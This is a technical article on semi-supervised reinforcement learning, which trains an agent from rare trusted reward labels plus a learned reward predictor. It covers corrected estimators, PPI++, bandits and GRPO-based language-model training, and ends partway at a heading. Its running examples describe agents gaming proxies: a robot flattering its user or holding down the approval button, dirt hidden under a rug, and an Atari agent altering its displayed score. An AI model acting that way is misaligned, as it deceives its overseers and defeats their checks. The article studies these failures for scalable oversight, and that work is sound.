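# Semi-supervised reinforcement learning: training an agent on rare true feedback and a learned proxy

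## The proposal: training when the true reward is rarely seen

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is a way to train an artificial agent when the people training it can give trustworthy scores to only a small share of its many attempts at a task. The training procedure has to estimate the scores for the rest. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a model on a few examples with known answers and many without.

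In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that plays a game, moves a robot arm or writes an answer) gets a score for how well it did on every attempt at its task. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy. Each complete attempt is called an episode, and its score is called the total reward. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more common. This method suits video games because the game computes the score automatically. Most tasks outside games have no such score, so somebody has to check whether a robot cleaned an office properly or whether a piece of advice was any good.

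Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at UC Berkeley, proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning in an informal essay in May 2016. A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, drew heavily on that essay in discussing "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system whose real objective takes too much time or money to evaluate often.

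### Labelled and unlabelled episodes

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes (or of single timesteps, in a finer-grained variant). The setup is otherwise the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. The true reward is the score the designers want the agent to maximize. A label is one observation of that reward by the trusted procedure, and the label rate, p, is the fraction of episodes that have one. In an unlabelled episode, the agent still observes each move it made, what followed, and everything else except the reward.

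Episodes can be chosen for labelling uniformly, with each equally likely to be picked, or actively, with the learner or a rule requesting labels where they would help most. Amodei and colleagues find the active version more interesting, and they want the learner to limit both its requests and its total training time. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* argues more generally that human attention should go to the cases most likely to be informative, rather than to every case or a random subset.

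Each episode has a true reward r and an indicator z, which equals 1 if the episode has a label and 0 otherwise. The designers care about the average of r over all episodes, labelled or not, but an agent that learns only from what it sees has access to the average of z × r. Under uniform labelling, z is independent of r, so the average of z × r is the labelling probability p times the average of r, and a policy that does best on labelled episodes also does best overall. This equality fails if the chance of a label depends on what happens in the episode. It also fails if the agent can tell beforehand which episodes will have labels, since a policy could then behave well only in those.

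That equality justifies the crude baseline that Amodei and colleagues use, which discards the unlabelled episodes and runs an ordinary algorithm on the labelled ones. Under uniform labelling this optimises the right objective, but it learns very slowly. If the ordinary algorithm needs 20,000 scored episodes, then at a label rate of 10% the agent has to run 200,000 and learns nothing from 180,000 of them. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning aims to use those 180,000 so that the agent learns almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label.

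### Cheap feedback as evidence

The unlabelled episodes are useful because they usually contain some easy-to-record signal of how well the agent did, such as a user's facial expression, a displayed score or a "thank you". Any such signal that correlates with the true reward is a proxy. When the true reward is too hard to obtain, designers commonly train directly on a proxy instead. The semi-supervised scheme is meant to avoid this.

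Suppose the user of a household robot carries a button and presses it whenever the robot does well. Reward is usually defined as the number of presses, so the best policy is whichever one produces the most presses, even if the robot gets them by flattering the user or by taking the button and holding it down.

The semi-supervised scheme uses a press as evidence of the true reward rather than as its definition, as the usual scheme does. The designers define the true reward separately, for example as the judgement a user would reach after an hour's inspection, and measure it only now and then because it takes more effort to measure. A press is usually good evidence of that judgement. But when an inspection follows a press that the robot earned by sliding rubbish behind the sofa, the label is low, and a model fitted to the labels can learn that presses in such circumstances are weak evidence.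 A model that estimates the reward of unlabelled episodes in this way, from whatever is visible in them, is called a reward predictor.

Christiano had in mind an application that cannot do without the predictor, the approval-directed agent. He had been working on such agents since 2014, and *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a later essay about his research programme, counts them among its foundations. For every action open to it, an approval-directed agent estimates the rating its overseer (the person or group responsible for it) would give that action after considering it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. It pursues no outcome of its own beyond that. The design has two advantages. A person can often judge a proposed step without being able to write down a goal that would stay sensible in every future circumstance. An overseer who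 rates carelessly should also end up with careless work, which is easier to notice and correct than energetic pursuit of a wrong goal. The main drawback is that the overseer's judgement limits the agent's performance, because an excellent move whose merit the overseer cannot see will score badly.

The procedure also needs ratings that reflect the stakes, because the agent chooses the action with the highest expected rating. For example, suppose an agent must either cross a bridge or take a slightly longer road. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always rates the better action 1 and the other 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a needless detour 0.995, because it wastes only a few minutes, the detour's expected rating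 rises to just above 0.995 and the agent takes it. A reward predictor trained on the overseer's ratings learns whatever scale they use.

Taken literally, the procedure would take far too much of the overseer's time. If the overseer needs an hour to consider each action, and the agent weighs twenty actions at each of a hundred steps, one task requires 2,000 hours of rating, about a working year. So the agent has to rely on predicted ratings, with the overseer supplying only enough true ones to keep the predictions accurate. An essay on the *human in the counterfactual loop* describes the starkest version of this arrangement. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, for example 0.001%. It consults a human only on heads, but either way it acts on its prediction of what the human would say if consulted. At that rate, the 2,000-rating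 task would trigger a consultation about once in fifty runs. The human's answer can arrive long after the decision, so the overseer can be very slow, even a whole democracy in the essay's extreme case.

### What a label costs

How rare the labels must be depends on how much they cost. If running the policy for one episode costs 1 and consulting the overseer once costs k, labelling a fraction p of the episodes raises the average cost of an episode to 1 + k × p. With k = 10, labelling every episode makes training eleven times as expensive as running the policy alone, and labelling one episode in ten doubles the cost. The overseer costs less than the policy only when it labels fewer than one episode in ten. With k = 1,000, labelling one episode in ten thousand adds 10%.

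These ratios matter because a developer can always train on the cheap proxy alone. Developers under competitive pressure will be tempted to skip careful oversight if it multiplies the cost of training by ten or a hundred, but an increase of 10% or 20% is much easier to accept.

One simple way to compare whole training runs is to count each episode as 1 unit and each label as 1,000, so a run with N episodes and F labels uses N + 1000F units. The second run below is the baseline that ignores unlabelled episodes.

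| Training run | Episodes (N) | Labels (F) | Cost (N + 1000F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode labelled | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20.02 million |
| 10% labelled, the rest ignored | 200,000 | 20,000 | 20.2 million |
| 0.05% labelled, the rest used | 1,000,000 | 500 | 1.5 million |

The baseline is slightly worse than labelling everything. It needs just as many labels and adds 180,000 useless episodes, so spreading labels thinly saves nothing by itself. The saving in the last row comes entirely from the drop in F, which leaves the method ahead of full labelling by a factor of thirteen despite running fifty times as many episodes. Even a method that ran a million episodes and needed 19,000 labels would be slightly better than full labelling.

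The 500 in that row is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic. A sceptic can object that 500 evaluations, or any small number, may be compatible with many different reward functions, some of which would lead to bad policies, and that more unlabelled episodes will not distinguish between them. This objection is strong when the true reward depends on something no proxy reflects. The exchange rate between episodes and labels also depends on the setting. A simulated episode costs much less than an hour of an expert's time, but wear on a physical robot's joints might make an episode nearly as expensive as a label.

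### The cleaning robot and the suggested algorithms

Amodei and colleagues develop the idea with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Its designers want to maximize something like how happy the user would be with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training episode, so the robot needs substitutes that take less effort to measure, and it can find them in stages. From a few detailed evaluations, it could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the evaluation well. Later it could learn that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and is still a useful approximation. Eventually it might learn a good cleaning policy from an extremely small number of detailed evaluations.

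The learner has to find out which proxies predict the reward and under what conditions each one is valid. For example, the amount of visible dirt predicts the reward fairly well if the robot has swept the room, but poorly if it has pushed the dirt under the rug. The authors also hope that rare but reliable approval would encourage the agent to be open with its user.

Amodei and colleagues sketch several ways to use unlabelled episodes. The most direct, supervised reward learning, fits a model to the labelled episodes that predicts reward from what the agent observed. It then uses the model to fill in the missing rewards, either giving these estimates less weight than real labels or attaching an explicit margin of uncertainty. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, later fitted such a model to human comparisons between pairs of short clips.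 Amodei and colleagues thought the approach highly feasible because many existing algorithms already contain something similar. For example, policy-gradient methods, which make actions that did better than expected more likely, often train an estimator of the expected reward. However, that estimator forecasts reward before the outcome is known, whereas a reward predictor evaluates an episode that has already finished.

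A second suggestion is to improve the predictor itself with the standard tools of semi-supervised or active learning. The agent might learn to recognize salient events, such as an explosion on the screen, and request the reward for them.

The remaining two leave the reward aside and use unlabelled episodes to learn how the world behaves. Many algorithms maintain a value for each situation, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect from there. They improve it by the Bellman update, which sets the value of a situation to the immediate reward for the best action plus the expected value of the situation that follows:

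V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + expected V(s′) ]

An unlabelled episode contains no observation of R, but it shows which situation s′ followed action a in situation s, so it makes the second term more accurate. Model-based algorithms, which learn a simulator of the environment and plan inside it, can train the simulator on unlabelled episodes for the same reason. Neither technique can supply a missing reward, so each would have to run alongside a reward predictor or a supply of labels.

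The first experiment they propose is deliberately easy. An agent learns a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart or swinging up a pendulum, but sees the reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The experiment tests whether the agent learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw the reward on every episode. They expected it to succeed because the reward in such tasks has a very simple structure. Success would therefore prove little. The state of the system shows whether the pole is upright, so a predictor can learn the reward from a handful of labels, and 10% is two hundred times the rate in the million-episode example above.

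The next test is Atari games, which allow more revealing variants. The agent can see the score on the screen, so it should learn from a few direct reward signals and rely on the displayed score for the rest. The experimenters could then let the agent alter the displayed score without altering the real one, require it to pause the game to see the score, or make it rely on rougher signs such as the sounds that accompany gains and losses. They could also hide the score and let the agent ask how many points it earned on the frame where an enemy ship blew up. Beyond games, the authors suggest robot locomotion or industrial control, with a human supplying the rewards directly if the agent needs few enough of them.

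### Another use of the same name

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) cites Christiano's essay and *Concrete Problems* as earlier discussions of the idea but defines the problem differently. In its version, whether the reward is available depends on where the episode takes place. A robot might learn in a laboratory, where sensors locate every object and a computer can work out the reward at each step, and then work in homes without such sensors. The paper's own example is a car that trains on closed courses and must then drive on public roads.

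Finn and colleagues assume a distribution over environments that share one reward function but may differ in other ways, such as the weight of an arm or the height of an obstacle. The agent can evaluate the reward in a small set L of labelled environments but never in a larger set U of unlabelled ones, and the aim is a policy that earns high expected reward across the whole distribution. The agent can practise in L without limit, so what is scarce is the variety of situations with labels, whereas in Christiano's version it is the number of labels. Under uniform labelling, unlabelled episodes differ from labelled ones only in lacking a score. In Finn and colleagues' version, the unlabelled episodes can contain situations that never appear in the labelled ones, and a reward predictor has to extrapolate to them.

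Their method tries to reduce the extrapolation by using experience from U to learn the reward as well as the policy. It first trains a policy in L, with a bonus for randomness so that the policy finds varied solutions, and records the resulting episodes. It then treats those episodes as demonstrations and searches for a reward function that explains them, assuming that the probability of an episode τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)). This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, but the demonstrations are the agent's own earlier successes instead of a human expert's. The method then repeats three steps: it runs the policy in U, updates the inferred reward so that the recorded episodes score well relative to the new ones, and updates the policy to maximize the inferred reward. The reward labels from L affect the inference only through their role in training the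 first policy.

Finn and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. They compared their method with the policy trained only in L, with "reward regression" (fitting a reward predictor to the labels from L, then using it to train in U), and with an "oracle" that could see the true reward everywhere. At steering a point robot round an obstacle, their method succeeded 79% of the time, the L-only policy 65%, and reward regression 29%. For a two-jointed arm reaching a target, the figures were 98%, 75% and 60%. Reward regression did improve on the L-only policy when a simulated cheetah had to jump a wall higher than any with labels, succeeding 73% of the time compared with 56%, while their method succeeded 79% of the time. In a version of the reaching task with camera images, their method succeeded 92% of the time and the L-only policy 69%.

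Reward regression is the closest of these methods to Christiano's proposal, and on two tasks it left the agent worse off than no further training. Poor extrapolation may not fully explain this, because the oracle had the true reward everywhere and still succeeded only 36% of the time on the obstacle task. Finn and colleagues attributed the oracle's result to shaping, because the true reward gave the learner too little guidance along the way and the inferred reward happened to give more. The success rates therefore reflect both how well a method estimated the missing reward and how easy that estimate was to learn from. The experiments were also small, with a few hundred to about two thousand sampled attempts per method. They do show that a predictor can mislead an agent in places where no labels arrive to correct it. Under Christiano's scheme, labels keep arriving from everything the agent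 does, including newly learned behaviour, so the designers can refit the predictor as the policy changes.

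## Combining a few true rewards with many predicted ones

Once designers have a reward predictor, they must decide how much weight to give its estimates relative to the few true rewards. This choice is easiest to study when estimating a single number, the average true reward of one fixed policy. A learner that estimates this number well can detect whether a change improved the policy, and methods that adjust a policy gradually rely on similar estimates.

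### Three estimates of one average

Suppose the policy runs N episodes under uniform labelling at rate p. Each episode has a true reward R and a predicted reward f.

The average of the labelled rewards is an unbiased estimate of the average true reward, but it is noisy because it uses only about p × N rewards. The average of f over all N episodes is much less noisy, but it estimates the average predicted reward, not the average true reward. If the predictor overrates episodes by 0.1 on average, this estimate converges to a value 0.1 too high as N grows.

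Bias in the predicted rewards does harm mainly when it differs between policies, as it usually does, because it can then change their ranking. Suppose one cleaning policy satisfies a careful inspector in 50% of episodes, and another, which hides dirt under a rug, does so in 40%. If the predictor's inputs don't show the hidden dirt, it may predict 60% for the second policy, and a learner that relies on the predictions will choose that policy.

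The corrected estimate uses both sources. It gives each episode the value

corrected reward = f + (1/p) × (R − f) if the episode has a label, and f if it does not

and averages these values over all N episodes. At a label rate of 1%, each labelled episode stands in for a hundred, so its prediction error counts a hundred times. The average of f supplies the steadiness, and the labelled errors supply an estimate of how wrong that average is.

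For an episode with prediction error d = R − f, the corrected value is f with probability 1 − p and f + d/p with probability p. Its expected value is therefore f + d = R, so the estimate is unbiased. This holds even if the predictor is poor, provided it was fitted on other episodes. If it had memorised the labelled rewards, its errors on them would be zero and the estimate would reduce to the average prediction. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which, with 100 labels, could divide the labelled episodes into ten groups and measure the errors in each group with a predictor trained on the other nine.

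The same two-valued calculation gives the noise. For an episode with error d, the luck of the labelling contributes a variance of d² × (1 − p)/p. Adding the ordinary variation of reward between episodes gives

variance of the corrected estimate = [ Var(R) + ((1 − p)/p) × mean squared prediction error ] / N

Take 10,000 episodes with a label rate of 1%, scored pass (1) or fail (0), and a policy that passes half of them. Var(R) is then 0.25. About 100 episodes have labels, so the labels-only estimate has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of √(0.25/100) = 0.050. Let the predictor be wrong on 10% of episodes, equally often in each direction. A wrong prediction misses by 1, so the mean squared error is 0.10 and the variance is (0.25 + 99 × 0.10)/10,000, or 0.001015. The standard error is about 0.032. Other predictors give other results on the same 10,000 episodes:

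| Predictor | Labels only: standard error | Predictions only: bias | Predictions only: standard error | Corrected: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 10%, errors balanced | 0.050 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| Wrong on 10%, always too generous | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| Wrong on 25%, errors balanced | 0.050 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| A coin flip | 0.050 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.071 |

The predictions in the first row have a tenth of the labels' noise, but they are unbiased only because their errors happen to cancel. Without labels, nobody could distinguish that row from the one below it, so the first row alone doesn't show that predictions are the best choice. The coin flip is also unbiased by accident, since it would give 50% even to a policy that always failed. The lower rows show the effect of using a bad predictor at full strength. The corrected estimate remains unbiased, but it is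 noisier than the labels alone once the predictor is wrong on more than a quarter of these episodes.

### The ceiling on what predictions can save

In the first row, a developer who used only labels would need 246 of them to match the precision that the corrected estimate reaches with 100. Running a million episodes with the same 100 labels would only lower the standard error from 0.0319 to 0.0316. The extra episodes determine the average prediction almost exactly, but the predictor's average error must still be estimated from 100 labelled cases. As N grows, the factor by which the correction reduces the number of labels needed approaches Var(R) divided by the mean squared prediction error, which here is 0.25/0.10, or 2.5.

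That gain is modest compared with the hopes for semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The illustrative million-episode run in the earlier cost comparison used 500 labels instead of 20,000, a forty-fold reduction. The corrected estimate could achieve the same reduction without losing precision only if the predictor were wrong on no more than about 0.6% of pass-or-fail episodes.

The limit on how much a predictor can help also changes as the policy improves. When a policy passes 90% of its episodes, Var(R) is only 0.09, and a predictor that is wrong on 10% of them makes the corrected estimate slightly worse than using labels alone. So a predictor that helped early in training can add noise later without becoming less accurate.

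### Older names and the tuning weight

Statisticians have used this estimate under several names. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) connects it to the difference estimators of survey sampling and to control variates, a simulation technique that subtracts the chance deviation of a quantity whose average is known. The paper also connects it to augmented inverse propensity weighting, which James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky developed in the 1990s for data with missing outcomes.

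Estimates of that last kind are called doubly robust, because they are right on average if either the assumed label rate is correct or the predictor's errors average to zero. If the designers believe the label rate is q when it is really p, the corrected estimate is off by (p/q − 1) times the average prediction error. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning the designers set the label rate themselves, so they know it. If episodes have different chances of a label, each needs its own probability in the formula. The guarantee covers only what the labels measure, so any systematic mistake by the overseer remains in the estimate.

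Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the name prediction-powered inference in 2023 for the case where a machine-learning model makes the predictions. Their version adds the average prediction on unlabelled cases to the average error on labelled ones. It divides the summed errors by the actual number of labels instead of by p × N, so a constant offset in the predictor cancels exactly. For the overgenerous predictor in the table, this reduces the standard error from 0.032 to about 0.030.

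A second version, PPI++, multiplies the prediction by a tuning weight λ wherever it appears. Setting λ to 0 gives the labels-only estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the full correction. When unlabelled episodes are plentiful, the best weight is the covariance of R and f divided by the variance of f. This reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) × Var(R)/n, where n is the number of labels and ρ is the correlation between true and predicted reward, so PPI++ saves a fraction ρ² of the labels. For the predictor with balanced 10% errors, λ and ρ are both 0.8, which saves 64% of the labels and raises the maximum reduction in variance from a factor of 2.5 to about 2.8. For the coin flip, the best λ is 0. If the best weight were known, PPI++ would therefore never do worse than labels alone.

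Only the square of the correlation matters, so a predictor with a strong negative correlation to the true reward is as useful as one with an equally strong positive correlation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) make this point about automatic scores for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. They compare pairs of translation systems, so the relevant correlation is between the difference in the two systems' human scores on each sentence and the difference in their automatic scores. Comparing two policies on the same tasks would likewise use the correlation between differences in true reward and differences in predicted reward.

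Measured savings have been smaller than in the example. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimated how often people prefer one language model's answers to another's, using a second model's judgements as the predictions. This reduced the number of human annotations needed by up to 12.2% with an off-the-shelf judge and up to 24.8% with one fine-tuned on earlier human judgements. By the ρ² rule, those savings correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50. Even with the larger saving, 100 human labels combined with predictions give only about the same precision as 133 human labels alone.

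Florian Dorner and colleagues proved that if the predictor is no more accurate than the policy it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many predictions are available. For example, if the policy passes 90% of its episodes and the predictor is 90% accurate, with as many false passes as false failures, the best-tuned estimate saves only about 20% of the labels. Large savings therefore require a predictor that judges the task better than the policy performs it. This is plausible for some tasks, such as proofs, which are often easier to check than to find, but doubtful for others.

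### When the predictions do not help

The guarantee that tuning never hurts assumes the learner knows the best λ. In practice, the learner has to estimate the covariance of R and f from the few labelled episodes. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much having to estimate this covariance hurts. The earlier guarantee for PPI++ was asymptotic, meaning it held as the number of labels grew without limit, but the method is most attractive when labels are few.

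Their clearest result concerns rewards and predictions that follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, with unlimited unlabelled data. PPI++ beats the labels-only average only if the correlation, in either direction, exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 100 labels the threshold is about 0.10, and with 20 it is 0.24. The algebra behind it is short. Relative to labels only, the variance of the tuned estimate is

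1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1)

The subtracted ρ² is the gain from the predictions, and the last term is the penalty for estimating λ. The sum is below 1 exactly when ρ² exceeds 1/(n − 2).

By this formula, tuning with 20 labels and a useless predictor inflates the variance by about 5%. Fixing λ at 1 instead would double the variance if the predictions vary as much as the rewards. With a correlation of 0.8, tuning removes more than half the variance even at 20 labels. Because the possible increase is fairly small in the Gaussian case, tuning looks like a sensible default unless there is good reason to think the predictor is worthless. Tuning can behave worse when rewards have rare extreme values, because a few labelled episodes then dominate the estimated covariance.

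Mani and colleagues found that using the same labels both to choose λ and to form the estimate slightly biases the estimate and makes it look more precise than it is. On real datasets, the resulting confidence intervals tended to be too narrow. Splitting the labels, so that each half sets λ for the other, fixes this but raises the Gaussian threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels. The difference matters for a learner that stops requesting labels once its estimate appears certain enough, because intervals that are too narrow can make it stop too early.

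### Choosing actions with the help of predictions

Besides estimating the average reward of a policy, an agent has to decide what to try next. The simplest setting for this decision is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best arm. The standard UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm computes an optimistic value for each arm, its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest value. Arms with few tries have wide margins, so the algorithm keeps returning to an arm until it has good evidence that the arm is inferior.

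Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, put the corrected estimate inside this algorithm. Each time the learner picks an arm, it sees the true reward and a model's prediction of it. For every arm it also has a pool of predictions computed beforehand, with no true rewards attached. Their algorithm, MLA-UCB, replaces each arm's average reward with

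average true reward − λ × (average prediction on the tries − average prediction in the pool)

and computes the margin from the smaller variance that results.

The predictions can help even when they contain no information about which arm is better. Suppose a video site is choosing between two recommendation rules, and its model predicts viewing time from a user's history alone, so the prediction is the same under either rule. The 50 users who happened to get rule A have an average prediction of 12 minutes, while the average over the pool is 10. These users are unusually keen viewers, which raises rule A's observed average. With λ = 1, the correction subtracts two minutes from that average, which removes some of the luck from the comparison.

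Ji and colleagues prove that when true and predicted rewards are jointly Gaussian, the regret bound of their algorithm, MLA-UCB, is never worse than the best achievable without predictions. It is strictly better if the two rewards are correlated for at least one inferior arm. The predictor's bias can be arbitrarily large, and the algorithm does not need its size as an input. Earlier methods for biased historical data required a known limit on the bias because they did not have biased and true rewards for the same cases. In simulations and in two applications, recommending videos and selecting a language model for a business, MLA-UCB consistently had lower regret than ordinary UCB.

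The result depends on conditions that an agent in training will often break. The pooled predictions must come from the same distribution as the ones the learner gets later, which is less plausible the older the records are. The result also assumes that a bandit's arms stay fixed, but a policy in training keeps changing what it does. Finally, the learner in this setting sees a true reward after every try, so tries are the scarce resource and the unlabelled data comes from elsewhere. Christiano's agent would see a true reward for only a few of its own tries.

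### Learning a sequence of decisions from partly labelled records

Medical records are closer to that situation. Hospitals hold data on many patients, but the outcome that matters, such as whether a patient responded to a drug, is often in free-text notes that a specialist has to read. Diagnostic codes and the terms mentioned in the notes are more easily obtained proxies for it. In *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues studied how to learn treatment rules from a small set of records with specialist-read outcomes and a large set with only proxies. The learning is off-policy, meaning the algorithm learns from decisions doctors have already made and never tries a treatment itself.

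The method starts from Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. With two treatment stages, it works backwards. It first fits a regression that predicts the final outcome from the patient's history and the second treatment. It then fits another that uses the earlier history and the first treatment to predict the first outcome plus the value of the best second treatment. At each stage, it recommends the treatment with the higher estimated value.

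The semi-supervised version has three steps. It first imputes the missing outcomes using a flexible model of everything in the record, including the proxies. It then refits that model so that, on the labelled patients, the remaining errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with each feature used in the Q-learning regressions. This refitting serves the same purpose as the correction term in the corrected estimate, and Sonabend-W and colleagues use cross-fitting here for the reason given earlier. Finally, it runs the Q-learning regressions on the large unlabelled set with the imputed outcomes. These regressions leave out the proxies, because they arise after the treatment and a doctor choosing a treatment cannot yet see them.

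Sequential decisions are more complicated than a single average because the first-stage outcome is both a result to be predicted and part of the history for the second stage. The second regression therefore involves the square of the first outcome and the product of the two outcomes. The method has to impute these quantities separately, because the square of an average is not the average of a square. A developer who fed each step's predicted reward into later steps as if it were real would get these terms wrong.

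Sonabend-W and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the resulting estimates are at least as precise as those from the labelled patients alone, even if the imputation model is wrong. As with any analysis of past treatment decisions, this guarantee assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. They also give a doubly robust estimate of how well the learned rule would perform, and applied the method to data from patients with inflammatory bowel disease.

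### Carrying the correction into policy gradients

Large models usually learn by policy gradient methods, taking a small step after each batch of episodes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that, with a proxy, these methods maximize the expected proxy reward on the assumption that the true reward will rise with it. The corrected reward makes this assumption unnecessary. One update would go as follows.

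1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. For each one, compute s, the direction in which to move the parameters to make that episode more likely (the gradient of its log-probability).
2. Predict a reward f for every episode. Choose each for labelling with probability p, and obtain the true reward R for the chosen ones.
3. Compute the corrected reward of every episode and subtract a baseline, a reference level that separates better-than-expected episodes from worse ones.
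4. Move the parameters along the average of s × (corrected reward − baseline).

Under uniform labelling, the corrected reward for each episode still averages to R, whatever s is, so the update points, on average, towards higher true reward. The labels have to come from the current policy, since errors measured on old behaviour may differ from those on new behaviour.

Because the correction is multiplied by 1/p, the update is right on average over many batches but badly wrong in most individual ones. At a label rate of 1%, an unlabelled pass-or-fail episode has a corrected reward of 0 or 1, as does a labelled one that the predictor got right. If the predictor expected a pass and the label is a fail, the corrected reward is 1 − 100 = −99. In a batch of 1,000 episodes with a predictor wrong on 10%, an average of one episode receives a correction this large. The others contribute about half a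 point each after the baseline is subtracted, but in largely unrelated directions, so their combined push is roughly 16 in the same units. One surprising label can therefore outweigh the other 999 episodes. About 37% of batches contain no corrected error, and in those the policy follows the predictor.

Larger batches and smaller steps reduce this noise but require more episodes. Cutting off extreme values also reduces it, but removes part of the correction and brings the bias back.

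A single corrected reward can also distort the baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLOO, a common method for language models, in which the model answers the same question several times and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. In a group of eight, one corrected reward of −99 lowers the baseline of the other seven by about 14 points, so the model would learn to favour all seven whatever their quality. Using the others' predicted rewards as the baseline avoids this and keeps the update unbiased, because an answer's baseline does not depend on that answer.

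GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used relative of RLOO, also divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Because this division is not linear, correcting the rewards before dividing gives a different result from correcting the finished gradients, and the correction no longer cancels the predictor's bias exactly.

### The corrected form in language-model training

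Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way in *ABC-Align*. They handled the division problem by normalizing true and predicted rewards separately, then combining the gradients. Their main reinforcement-learning experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics problems with eight answers per problem. On 5%, 10% or 30% of the problems, an automatic check against the known answer gave the true reward, and a noisier reward model scored the same answers. Only the reward model scored answers to the other problems.

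They compared four ways of using these scores. The first used only the problems with true rewards. The second, "naive combined", pooled true and predicted rewards as if they were interchangeable. The third, PP-SSL, used the unbiased corrected gradient with a tuning weight. The fourth, their own ABC-Align, deliberately allows some bias. ABC-Align scored highest on held-out problems, with 72.1% correct at a label rate of 5% and 75.2% at 30%. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points lower, and the other two did worse still.

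PP-SSL's advantage over pooling, the more obvious method, supports the correction. *TraPO* (2025), for example, builds on a hybrid reward that checks answers against the truth where it is known and elsewhere rewards agreement among the model's own answers. At a label rate of 1%, 99% of pooled rewards are predictions, and adding unlabelled problems raises that share. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) also obtains unbiased gradients, but without correcting individual episodes. It estimates how often the reward signal flips a pass to a fail or the reverse, and adjusts for those rates.

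ABC-Align's extra gain comes from giving up on the ceiling described earlier. An unbiased gradient must give the labelled data full weight, and its variance cannot fall below a floor set by the number of labels. Frankel and colleagues instead give the labelled correction a weight a between 0 and 1, which leaves a fraction 1 − a of the predictor's bias in place. When unlabelled data are plentiful, the weight that minimizes the mean squared error of one update is

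a = bias² / (bias² + variance floor)

If the floor corresponds to a standard error of 0.03 and the predictor's bias is also 0.03, then a is one half and the mean squared error halves. If the bias is 0.10, a is 0.92 and the mean squared error falls by only 8%. The benefit is large only when the bias is too small to detect reliably from the labels, but the learner has to estimate the bias from those same labels. Mani and colleagues point to a similar "no free lunch" result in earlier work on mixing biased and unbiased estimates.

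One reward-model experiment also suggests that better use of the predictions doesn't explain the whole gain. With true preferences on 5% of the data and a scorer with random weights supplying the rest, ABC-Align reached 71% accuracy, while PP-SSL and the labels-only method both reached 66%. The scorer agreed with human preferences half the time, which is chance level for a choice between two answers. Its predictions should have been useless, so some of the five-point gain presumably came from another effect of the method, such as smaller or smoother updates.

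Minimizing the error of each update may also be the wrong aim for a long training run, because random errors in successive updates tend to cancel, while a bias pushes in the same direction every time. In the example with a equal to one half, every update has a bias of 0.015. If the true gradient changed little over 1,000 updates with fresh labels in each, the unbiased method's average error would shrink from 0.03 to about 0.001, while the biased method's would stay near 0.015. Frankel and colleagues recognise this bias and describe a variant that removes it over time. Their experiments drew labels from a fixed subset of problems, so the noise could cancel less than it would if an overseer kept evaluating new episodes throughout training.

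## Training the reward predictor from few labels

A correction can remove a predictor's bias, but the number of labels it saves depends on the predictor's accuracy. Designers have to achieve that accuracy with the same few labels. The predictor also has to stay accurate as the policy changes, so designers usually train the two together.

### The training loop

1. The current policy runs a batch of episodes.
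2. An overseer labels a few of them, or short excerpts from them.
3. A learning algorithm fits the predictor to all the labels gathered so far.
4. The predictor scores every episode, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward.
5. The overseer labels some episodes from the adjusted policy, and the cycle repeats.

The predictor needs the fresh labels in step 5 because early labels cover only early behaviour. An untrained cleaning robot leaves dirt in plain view, so its first labels include no examples of dirt hidden under a rug. If the robot later starts hiding dirt, the predictor will rate that behaviour highly until an inspector labels it.

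The designers also have to decide when to use the labels. Using most of them at the start leaves few for later behaviour, but saving them means the policy first learns from a poor predictor. Christiano and colleagues labelled some behaviour from an untrained policy, then let the labelling rate fall in inverse proportion to the number of steps taken, so each doubling of the training run gets about the same number of labels. For example, the second million steps get about as many labels as the next two million, or the four million after that.

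### Steps or episodes, scores or comparisons

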